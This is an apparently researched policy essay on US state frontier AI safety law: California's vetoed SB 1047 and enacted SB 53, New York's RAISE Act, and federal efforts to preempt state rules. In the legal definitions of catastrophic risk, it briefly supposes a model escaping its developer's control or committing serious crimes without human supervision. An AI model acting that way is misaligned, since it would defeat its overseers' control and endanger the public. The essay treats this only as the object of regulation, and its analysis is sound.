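# Would US states enact binding safety rules for frontier AI if Congress left them free to?

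## The question and what counts as a binding safety rule

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the safety of the most powerful AI systems, but Congress has not. Since 2025 the White House and members of Congress have tried several times to stop states from writing such laws. Some people who want stronger safety rules have considered accepting a block on state laws in exchange for a federal safety law. Whether that would be a good bargain depends on what the states would do if Congress left them alone.

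The state laws share most of their vocabulary, according to a comparison of six state bills in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS. A frontier model is an AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need over 3,000 years to do that many, so developers use many thousands of chips at once, and few companies can afford to. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to mass casualties (more than 50 deaths, in the laws already enacted) or to about $1 billion in damage, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. A safety framework is the document in which a developer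 says how it assesses and limits these risks.

### What advocates would give up

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. In a preemption trade, safety advocates accept limits on state law in exchange for a federal frontier AI law. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht urges trading somewhat broader preemption of state AI legislation for strong but narrow federal rules on frontier safety. Dean Ball, another AI policy writer, drafted a version in *Be It Enacted* that pairs permanent federal transparency rules with a preemption that lapses after three years.

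In such a trade, advocates lose only what states would otherwise have enacted and kept in force, so that is the baseline. For any one kind of rule, the expected loss is roughly p × k × v, where p is the chance that some state would enact the rule during the preemption period, k is the chance that the rule would then survive, and v is its value beyond anything the federal law supplies. To use invented numbers, if p is 0.5 and k is 0.6, advocates give up 30 percent of that value. If p is only 0.05 and k is unchanged, they give up 3 percent, and a modest federal law would more than make up for the loss.

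People who have studied the trade disagree mainly about p. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, assessed the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 House draft that would preempt state laws on AI model development for three years. He thought its federal safety rules were the best anyone had yet proposed but still judged the draft net-negative, mainly because it would block laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029. He argued that as models improve, their risks become harder to deny, and legislatures will pass laws that were politically unrealistic in 2026.

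Leicht, writing well before the 2026 midterm elections, expected something close to the opposite. He thought voters would care more about AI, but that their concern would be about jobs and children, and he saw no way for that concern to produce rules on catastrophic risk. Child-safety groups and unions will join a campaign against a blanket ban on state laws because the ban threatens the bills they each want. They have no such reason to spend effort on a frontier AI clause that other groups want, and a well-funded industry opponent can single out that clause and defeat it. He doubted that even "warning shots", meaning alarming incidents short of catastrophe, would change this. The incidents of 2026 have since partly tested that doubt.

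A second dispute concerns the scope of the House draft. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock, argues that the draft covers only the development of AI *models*, so most state AI laws would survive because they deal with chatbots, hiring software and other products built on models. But the reply accepts that the clause covers state frontier safety laws, so states would lose their laws on catastrophic risk under either reading.

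### Five levels of obligation

The phrase "safety rule" covers very different things, and calling some rules "substantive" does not help much, because the word is used inconsistently. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, observed that state bills on AI developers "largely focus on transparency, not substantive requirements". The FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill, uses "substantive obligations" to describe transparency itself. It is clearer to look at what a rule makes a company do. Suppose an invented company, Northlight, has trained a model that might help an amateur produce a dangerous pathogen. A state could ask Northlight to do any of the following.

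1. Publish a safety framework. Northlight has to post a document on how it tests for this danger. It posts two vague pages and has complied.
2. Follow the framework. Northlight wrote that biologists would test every model for two weeks before release. It releases this one after three days, and the attorney general can fine it. Nothing stops Northlight from promising only three days in the next edition.
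3. Have an outsider audit whether the company follows it. An independent firm goes through Northlight's records once a year and reports whether the two weeks of testing took place.
4. Meet a standard that the company did not write. A state agency forbids the release of any model that raises amateurs' scores on a set laboratory-planning test by more than a fixed amount, whatever the developer's own framework allows.
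5. Be subject to a state power to block or stop a model. An official reads the test results and orders Northlight to hold the model back, or to withdraw it.

All five levels are binding in the sense that a company breaks the law by ignoring them, unlike the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies signed at Seoul in 2024. At the first three levels, though, the company largely decides what it has to do. Bullock gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which he thinks complies with California's law through a barebones framework written in general terms. He sees no realistic way for the state to demand more. A requirement to follow such a framework adds little because the company has promised little in it.

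Audits are the hardest to classify. An auditor who only checks whether Northlight follows its own document adds no new requirement. Bullock uses the word more broadly, to include an outside judgement of whether the company's precautions are *adequate*. That applies a standard the company didn't write, so some authors count audits as substantive. But a finding of inadequacy has force only if the law requires the company to act on it, and Bullock found the House draft unclear on this. The term "substantive mandate" fits levels 4 and 5 better, because only at those levels does someone other than the company or an auditor it pays decide what is safe enough.

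The answer to the title question depends on which level of rule counts as binding. If level 1 or 2 is enough, three states have already enacted such a rule. At level 3, the answer is yes in Illinois, which has made outside audits compulsory, while California and New York dropped similar clauses from their drafts before the final texts. At level 4, no state has a standard in force in early December 2026, although California's outgoing and incoming governors both say they want one. States have made the least progress on level 5. The closest provision in a major bill was the "kill switch" in SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, which concerned the full shutdown of models that passed certain risk thresholds. CSIS found no such provision in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York as of June 2026. The remaining uncertainty is about levels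 4 and 5, and the rest of the argument over preemption depends heavily on them.

### Ceilings and floors

Congress can displace state law to different degrees. Suppose a federal statute requires all large frontier developers to be audited every two years, while one state requires an audit every year and another every four years. If the federal rule is a ceiling, the first state can no longer require yearly audits. If it is a floor, the yearly requirement survives and only the weaker four-year rule is displaced. A moratorium bars states from enforcing their rules whether or not Congress has set one of its own, so neither state could require an audit, and there might be no federal requirement either.

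Federal ceilings on state regulation are familiar in American law. *AI Federalism* (Bullock 2025) points out that the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act prohibits states from setting requirements for medical devices that differ from the federal ones. But the federal rules for medical devices are detailed, and a ceiling over a thin federal rule leaves much more unregulated.

Whether a federal law sets a floor or a ceiling is close to decisive for the baseline. Under a true floor, states can still enact rules at levels 4 and 5, so advocates who accept one give up very little. If they accept a ceiling, they give up all of p × k × v for as long as it lasts. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to replace a ceiling with a floor. A floor can be difficult to apply because someone has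 to decide which law is more protective. For example, a state that requires incident reports within a day but no audits is stricter than the imagined federal statute in one respect and laxer in another.

### The federal attempts so far

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI for ten years. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, noted that the ban would have covered design and performance requirements for frontier models, such as those in SB 1047 and in New York's RAISE bill. As the ban moved through the Senate, its backers softened it by renaming it a "temporary pause", exempting laws of general application, tying it to federal broadband money and offering to cut the term to five years. Then Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had worked on the compromise,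 abandoned it. The Center for American Progress quotes her fear that it would let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On July 1, 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the ten-year moratorium from the bill.

That margin doesn't show how many senators want states to regulate frontier AI. Blackburn's stated objection was not about catastrophic risk, and supporters of preemption, including Senator Ted Cruz, resumed their push within months. In November 2025 Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as must-pass. President Trump publicly called for a single federal standard. Several House Republicans objected on grounds of federalism, according to Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI*, which itself favours preemption. In early December Steve Scalise,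 the House majority leader, conceded that the defence bill was not the best place for it. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argues that both attempts failed because the sponsors offered no meaningful federal standard to replace the state laws, and this united child-safety groups, populist conservatives, AI safety advocates and the left against them.

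The sponsors of preemption also needed Democratic votes in the Senate. Outside the budget process, a bill needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Bullock estimated in late 2025 that Republicans would have to win over seven Democrats. The sponsors therefore had to offer something in exchange for preemption, and a federal safety law was the obvious choice.

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. On March 20, 2026, the White House released a framework for legislation. It proposed that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". According to AP, states would keep their general laws on fraud and child protection, their authority over where data centres are built, and control of their own AI purchases. The framework was a request to Congress and changed no state law. *The Federal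 AI Policy Framework*, a commentary by a writer worried about catastrophic risk, welcomed the return to ordinary legislation but complained that the framework would override state laws where they mattered most and put "essentially nothing" in their place. The House draft of June 2026 went further toward meeting that complaint by combining federal disclosure rules and audits with the three-year preemption reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed a preemption statute.

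### Observing states under threat

State legislators have therefore written nearly all of their frontier AI laws during federal efforts to void them. Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind both SB 1047 and the state's 2025 law, told The New Republic that the preemption push was like "a Night of the Living Dead". This makes it harder to estimate the baseline, which is what states would do without the threat of preemption.

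The threat may have weakened bills. Utah's HB 286 would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, which are mostly obligations at levels 1 and 2. A House committee approved it without dissent. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) recounts that in February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, and that the bill died in the Senate. Bullock observed in 2025 that Colorado's broad AI law had built support for federal preemption before it took effect. Sponsors elsewhere who wanted to protect state authority therefore had reason to keep their bills mild, even without direct pressure from the White House.

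The threat of federal preemption may also have hurried states. A legislature that expects Congress to block state laws has reason to act first, and perhaps to give Congress a text to copy. Bullock found that some of the transparency provisions in the June 2026 House draft came almost word for word from California's law. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while the Senate was arguing over the moratorium. That timing fits a rush and an ordinary calendar equally well, because New York's regular session ends in June anyway.

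It is hard to tell whether federal pressure led Colorado to weaken its AI Act. The Justice Department and xAI sued over the act, and the governor signed a weaker replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. But the Carnegie Endowment had noted in September 2025, months before the executive order, that Colorado's leaders were already considering revisions.

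The threat of federal preemption may have weakened state bills or hurried their passage, and nobody has measured the net effect. The laws states have passed could therefore understate or overstate what they would do if Congress left them free. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024 is an important case without this problem, because it came eight months before the House passed the moratorium. But it is only one case, from a time when models were far less capable.

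Several other kinds of evidence help, though each has weaknesses. Drafting histories in California, New York and Illinois show which obligations sponsors wanted, which were dropped and at whose insistence. This makes it easier to distinguish a governor's objections from the federal government's. Copies of those laws in other states give a rough idea of how far p extends beyond a few large Democratic states, though a copied disclosure law is weak evidence that legislators want a standard. California's proposals after the incidents of 2026 bear directly on levels 4 and 5, but they are only proposals. Campaign spending, election results and polls indicate what legislators stand to gain or lose by voting for strict rules. Older fields in which states led, such as privacy, offer full histories rather than two or three years of evidence, but the analogy to AI is imperfect. Court rulings and enforcement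 records bear on k, the chance that an enacted rule continues to constrain anybody.

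## California's vetoed bill of 2024 and the narrower law of 2025

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, under which a company could have broken the law by releasing a dangerous AI model even if it had fully followed its own safety framework. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, by the same senator, which has no such rule. How much the two bills show about what states would do if Congress left them free depends on why the rule was dropped, so the drafting history matters as much as the final texts.

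### What SB 1047 asked of developers

Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. In its final form, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these (training it further on new data), if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill had no revenue threshold, so a new company with no customers would have been covered once it had spent enough on training.

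The bill defined the danger, "critical harm", as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from serious crimes that a model commits with little human supervision. Other harms of comparable gravity also counted.

Some of SB 1047's duties resemble those in the laws now in force. The bill required a developer to write a safety and security protocol (its term for a safety framework), publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full text on request (level 1). It also required the developer to make sure that its staff carried out the protocol as written (level 2). But SB 1047 set stricter standards than later laws for the protocol itself, which had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to tell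 easily whether the company had met them. A barebones framework like the one Bullock attributes to xAI would probably have failed that test.

From January 2026, each developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year, a level 3 duty. The auditor would have checked compliance with all of the developer's main duties under the bill, including the duty to take reasonable care, and so could have reported that the developer's own protocol was inadequate even if the developer had followed it.

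The level 4 duties were the bill's main requirements. Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to shut it down promptly. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, keep the results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model or use it commercially if there was still an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, even if the developer had followed its own framework.

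The bill set no number or fixed test for what counted as an unreasonable risk. A court would have decided, considering among other things the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. That comparison tied the standard partly to industry practice, so a careless company might have looked average if its competitors were careless too. But these considerations were "relevant but not conclusive", and a judge could have found that the whole industry fell short. A state agency would have published guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, which developers would have had to consider but not obey. This was a loose form of level 4, close to ordinary negligence law.

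The much-discussed "kill switch" provision would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down. The developer would have controlled the switch, and its own protocol would have described when to use it. No state official could have ordered a model shut down, and no company would have needed a licence to release one. The bill came closest to level 5 by letting the attorney general ask a court for an injunction while the shutdown requirement ensured that the developer would be technically able to obey it.

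The attorney general could also sue for money. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum would be $100 million for the first violation and $300 million for later ones. A developer that failed to publish its protocol but caused no harm or imminent threat would not face this penalty, though the attorney general could still seek a court order.

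### The August amendments and the votes

The legislature amended SB 1047 ten times, and Wiener made the largest concessions in mid-August 2024, as the bill left its last Assembly committee. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, describes the changes. Wiener removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications of compliance. He also dropped the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have supervised developers, and moved its main tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. He limited civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent risk and removed the explicit mention of shutdown and deletion as remedies.

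The safety standard also changed, from "reasonable assurance" that a developer's models would not cause critical harm to "reasonable care". The new wording suggests a promise about the company's conduct rather than the result, so a careful developer whose model did something nobody could have foreseen would have been legally safer under it.

Some of the changes went against the industry. The same amendments replaced guidance for auditors with binding state rules, required developers to publish redacted protocols and audit reports, and kept the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Wiener's concessions mostly concerned enforcement and institutional arrangements. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes had weakened the bill but improved its chances in the Assembly.

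Wiener had taken some of the changes from Anthropic, itself a frontier AI developer. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote a letter listing the bill's advantages and drawbacks. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, supported the bill more warmly. Its other sponsors were Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The California Chamber of Commerce and much of the technology industry opposed the bill.

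The Senate had passed an earlier text by 32 to 1 in May. According to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly passed the final text by 48 to 16 on August 28 and the Senate agreed by 30 to 9 the next day. A press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, gives the Assembly vote as 49 to 15. Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine while the bill was getting milder.

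California's constitution lets the legislature override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. SB 1047 passed the Senate with enough votes to meet that threshold but was six votes short of it in the Assembly, where 15 members did not vote. The legislature did not override the veto.

### Newsom's reasons, and the replies to them

Newsom objected to the design of the bill. He wrote that he disagreed with people who thought the risks were imaginary or should be left to the federal government, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

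Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, first objected to the bill's threshold, which picked out models by the computation and money that went into them. He said this took no account of whether a system works in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. A large model would face "stringent standards" even if it only drafted greeting cards.

The reply is that the harms the bill covered hardly depend on where a model is used. If a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, it has that ability whether its owner sells it to hospitals or to card shops, and the amateur only needs access. Regulating by use makes more sense for hiring software, where the harm lies in a decision about a particular applicant. The bill would also have burdened the developer of the greeting-card model less than the veto message implies. The developer would have had to pay for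 tests, paperwork and an audit, but could have released the model freely if the tests showed no unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Newsom also feared that the bill would give the public a "false sense of security" about the state's control of the technology, because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. This is a fair reason to widen the bill but an odd reason to veto it, since the veto left both large and small models without such rules. The argument supports a veto only if regulating large models would have made people stop worrying about the others, and Newsom offered no evidence that it would.

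Still, SB 1047 did handle small models badly. From 2027, the Government Operations Agency was to update the computing thresholds every year so that they covered models posing significant risk. But the agency could not change the $100 million cost floor, which was set by the statute and rose with inflation. If training became much cheaper, a dangerous model could have cost $20 million to train and fallen outside the bill until the legislature amended it.

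Newsom's demand for evidence is the hardest objection to answer. He wanted a solution "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning a study of what the systems can do and how fast that is changing. He also said California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Together, these positions imply that the evidence has to come from testing and forecasting. SB 1047 would have produced some of it by requiring companies to run tests and keep records that others could check.

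But that reply defends levels 1 to 3 better than level 4, the substantive mandate, against which the objection has real force. To enforce the release ban, a judge would have had to decide how much risk is too much when there was no settled way to measure it. Companies might have faced nine-figure penalties based on that judgement. The objection should weaken as measurement improves, and Newsom presented it that way, writing that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself."

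### What else may explain the veto

Newsom's veto message shows that he was thinking about the industry. He noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". Business groups had made the same argument, and after the veto CalChamber, the state chamber of commerce, thanked the governor and said that the bill would have put California's place as a global hub of innovation "at tremendous risk". The Los Angeles Times put the industry's opposition in its headline, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations".

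These documents show that the industry wanted a veto and that its prosperity mattered to Newsom. Readers can only infer whether lobbying changed his mind, or whether he was thinking of donors or higher office, because a governor who sincerely thought the bill was premature would have written much the same veto message.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law with the features he had criticised in SB 1047. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, applies regardless of whether a model is used in a hospital or a card shop, and does not cover small specialised models. It also adds a revenue test that narrows the main duties further. The threshold therefore probably did not decide the veto by itself. Newsom may have accepted it in SB 53 because a crude threshold matters less when it triggers only a duty to publish, and because disclosure produces the evidence he had asked for. But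 that explanation also implies that his real objection was to how much SB 1047 demanded of the companies it covered.

### The expert report of June 2025

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to advise the state. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the working group, which published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on June 17. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) does not argue for or against any particular bill. It offers eight principles under the motto "trust but verify" and recommends public disclosure, whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation and a system for reporting incidents.

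They took a broader view of evidence than the veto message might suggest, and wanted policymakers to use simulations, adversarial testing and comparisons with other industries as well as harms that have already happened. They drew on the history of tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about cancer, and of energy companies, whose internal studies had projected serious damage long before the public knew about it.

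Bommasani and colleagues also thought that training compute works best as an easy first filter for who needs closer scrutiny, which is roughly how SB 1047 had used it. They cautioned against thresholds based on company size, because small companies can build influential and potentially risky models. None of their eight principles proposes a release standard or a state power to stop a model. The report therefore supported levels 1 and 3 but contained nothing that a sponsor could cite for level 4.

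The report also came out just after the House passed its ten-year moratorium, and the Office of the Governor of California announced it as the state's answer to the moratorium in *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025). Newsom now had a reason to sign an AI safety law that he had lacked in 2024, because signing one would show that the state meant to keep its authority.

### How SB 53 gained an audit and lost it

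SB 53 began as a bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The Senate passed it in that form by 37 to 0, so the margin is little evidence of support for safety rules. Wiener added those rules in the Assembly in July 2025, after the expert report. The July 8 text required developers to publish safety protocols and risk assessments and to report serious incidents. It did not require audits, and it left the penalty blank.

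The Assembly's privacy committee then strengthened SB 53. Bennett (2025), the committee's analyst, argued in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* that AI companies should not assess themselves without outside checks, just as a teacher would not let students grade their own exams. Wiener agreed to yearly independent audits, which would have tested whether a company complied with its own protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough for an auditor to tell. The audits would begin only in 2030 because critics had pointed out that few qualified AI auditors existed. Bennett thought a legal requirement would help create a market for auditors. The committee also added a revenue threshold of $100 million and a duty to disclose whether a company could shut its model down. Unlike SB 1047, this version did not require companies to be able to do so.

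Wiener had removed the audit from the bill by September 5. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) lists this first among the changes he made "to address opposition concerns". He had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, and removed both whistleblower protection for contractors and the attorney general's power to redefine which companies the law covers. A state department may now only recommend changes in scope, so extending the law requires another statute.

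These concessions won little visible goodwill. The committee still listed the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opponents, though the analyst warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The state chamber of commerce and two technology trade associations remained opposed unless Wiener amended the bill further. They called a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for 60 days to correct violations. They also cited the working group to argue against the revenue threshold, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer whose models matter. Anthropic supported SB 53 and praised it for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts".

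Under the law as enacted, a large frontier developer must write and publish a safety framework, comply with it, review it at least once a year and give reasons for material changes within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have lighter reporting duties. The law also bars retaliation against employees who report serious dangers.

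A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The September changes weakened these rules by narrowing what counts as an incident. Under the July text, any theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, would have been reportable. Now a theft is reportable only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Developers therefore don't have to report the theft of a dangerous model before the thief has used it, when an early warning could still help.

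| | SB 1047, as the legislature passed it | SB 53, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training cost, plus some fine-tuned models | Over 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the main duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks or crimes by a model | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
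| Publish a safety framework (level 1) | Yes | Yes |
| Follow it (level 2) | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audit (level 3) | Yearly from 2026 | No |
| Standard the company did not write (level 4) | Reasonable care, shutdown capability, no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | No |
| State power to stop a model (level 5) | Only by asking a court for an injunction | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life |
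| Maximum penalty for developers | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent, if there is harm or imminent threat | $1 million per violation, with no harm needed |

Suppose Northlight, the invented developer from the previous section, finds that its new model helps amateurs plan work on a pathogen, and releases it with weak safeguards. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued that the risk was unreasonable and asked a judge to halt the release. Under SB 53, if Northlight promised in its framework only that managers would weigh the test results before release, and they did, the release is lawful. Northlight has to publish a summary of the bad results, which may embarrass it, but it can keep selling the model. If it broke its own framework, it risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company large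 enough for the rule to apply.

SB 53 is tougher than the vetoed bill in one respect, because it lets the state fine a company for failing to publish a framework or report an incident even when nobody is harmed.

### A hard limit, or one governor's judgement?

A pessimist could conclude from this history that California will not enact a substantive mandate. Wiener had once steered one through both houses, but he did not try again in 2025. Even an audit requirement that would have started five years later, and checked companies only against their own commitments, was dropped from the bill in less than two months. The most sympathetic large AI company welcomed SB 53 partly because it lacked what made SB 1047 distinctive. Level 4 looks unlikely if level 3 was too much in 2025.

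California's legislature passed level 4 duties with the votes of 60 percent of the Assembly and three quarters of the Senate, which is an obvious problem for the pessimistic view. Members who expect a veto can vote for a bill to please advocates without having to live with the law, so it seems right to give these votes somewhat less weight. But the events of August 2024 suggest that the discount should be modest. Wiener gave up a regulator and most of the penalties shortly before the floor votes, and he would have had less reason to do so if members had regarded the bill as a gesture, though he may also have had the governor in mind.

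The mildness of SB 53 is also not independent evidence of a limit. Wiener was writing for the governor who had just vetoed his stronger bill and had appointed the experts whose report would be used to judge the next one. Treating the 2024 veto and the 2025 text as two separate failures of level 4 therefore counts much the same fact twice.

The removal of the audit requirement is different, because Newsom's experts had endorsed third-party assessment and the committee had put it into the bill. Federal pressure is a poor explanation, since the Senate killed the moratorium on July 1, the committee took up the audit on July 16, and the audit was dropped in September, before Republican leaders renewed their push. The committee's own account suggests that the bill's opponents were responsible. The documents don't show whether they persuaded legislators directly or persuaded Wiener that the governor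 would listen to them. Either way, organised companies could get a modest duty removed from a bill popular enough to pass, and a willing governor would not necessarily have prevented that.

The veto looks more like one governor's judgement at the time than a lasting obstacle to such a law. Newsom's strongest objection concerned the state of the evidence in 2024, and in 2026, after a series of AI incidents, he came to want a safety standard set by the state. A lasting obstacle would probably not have shifted so quickly. For the estimate of p, the 2024 votes suggest that a governor willing to sign could have had a level 4 law that required reasonable care and left the details to the courts. The votes are much weaker evidence that legislators would have passed a fixed numerical limit on what a model may do, or required a licence to release one, because SB 1047 contained neither.

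## How New York's RAISE Act was passed and then rewritten

Less than nine months after Newsom vetoed California's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, New York's legislature passed a similar ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers replace nearly all of its text, and the replacement contains no such ban. New York is therefore the second state where the legislature passed a level 4 rule for frontier models and the governor blocked it.

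### The bill of June 2025

Assembly Member Alex Bores introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in March 2025, and Andrew Gounardes led it in the Senate. Both are Democrats, but the Senate sponsors included two Republicans, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version both houses passed on June 12, covered companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models. It had no revenue test, so a company that met these conditions would have had the same duties as Google even if it had sold nothing. It also covered some models made by distillation, which means using a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

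Before deploying a model, a developer had to put a safety and security protocol into effect, publish a redacted copy, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. These duties were at levels 1 and 2, while two other clauses were at level 4. A developer needed "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it could not deploy a model if doing so would create such a risk. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that, without meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

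Under the ban, a court could have found a deployment illegal even if the developer had sincerely judged the model safe. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, summarised the ban at the time as applying to models that the developer itself determines to be unreasonably risky, but the bill contains no such condition. The bill's definition of "deploy" also included the developer's own use of a model for anything other than development, evaluation or legal compliance, so keeping a dangerous model away from customers would not have been enough to comply.

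The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, without having to show that anyone had been harmed, and could also ask a court for an injunction. The first draft, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had set the limits at 5 percent and 15 percent of what the developer had spent on computing power for its frontier models. Both versions set the same limits for a company that had spent $200 million. If a company had spent $2 billion, the change cut the maximum for a first violation from $100 million to $10 million.

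### Who removed the audit

Accounts of the Act disagree about when it lost its outside audit requirement. The law firm Cooley, in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), attributes the removal to the amending law that Hochul signed in March 2026. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), an alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists a yearly independent audit among the duties in the Act she signed in December 2025.

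The bill texts contradict both. The March draft and the text that the New York State Senate printed on June 3 required an annual audit. The next print, dated June 9 in the legislative record on Open States, has no audit requirement. The two houses passed that version three days later, so Hochul could not have removed the requirement. Cooley probably worked from an earlier print, because it also describes a $5 million spending test for a single model, which the sponsors had removed from the definition of a large developer by June 9.

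Along with the audit, the sponsors that week gave up protection for whistleblowers, the duties of companies about to train their first frontier model, and a clause that would have let courts look past corporate structures designed to avoid liability. The protocol no longer had to state its requirements specifically enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed them.

The June 9 text also narrowed developers' responsibility for what other people do with a model. Earlier drafts counted harm by a third party if the developer had made it "substantially easier or more likely". The new wording counted it only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the third party's conduct was foreseeable as a probable consequence, and reasonable precautions could have prevented it. This partly addressed a complaint in the R Street Institute's letter *Coalition Urges New York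 Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* that developers could not foresee every misuse of products that others build on their models. The letter's other main argument was that fixed checks before deployment are a poor fit for a technology that improves through rapid testing and revision.

Most of the June changes reduced the bill's burden on developers, which looks like the result of bargaining. The texts don't give reasons for the changes, so it is unclear whether the sponsors were trying to satisfy companies, other legislators or the governor.

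New York's legislature dropped the audit requirement (level 3) but kept the ban on unreasonable risk (level 4), so the political difficulty of a rule need not rise with its level. This matters for the argument over California, where the loss of even a delayed audit in 2025 made a level 4 rule look further out of reach. Cost may explain New York's choice. Every company has to pay for an audit every year, whereas a ban on unreasonable risk may cost a confident company little until the attorney general sues. Gounardes has since tried to restore a weaker outside check through another bill, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law*, which concerns outside verifiers of whether developers follow their own frameworks.

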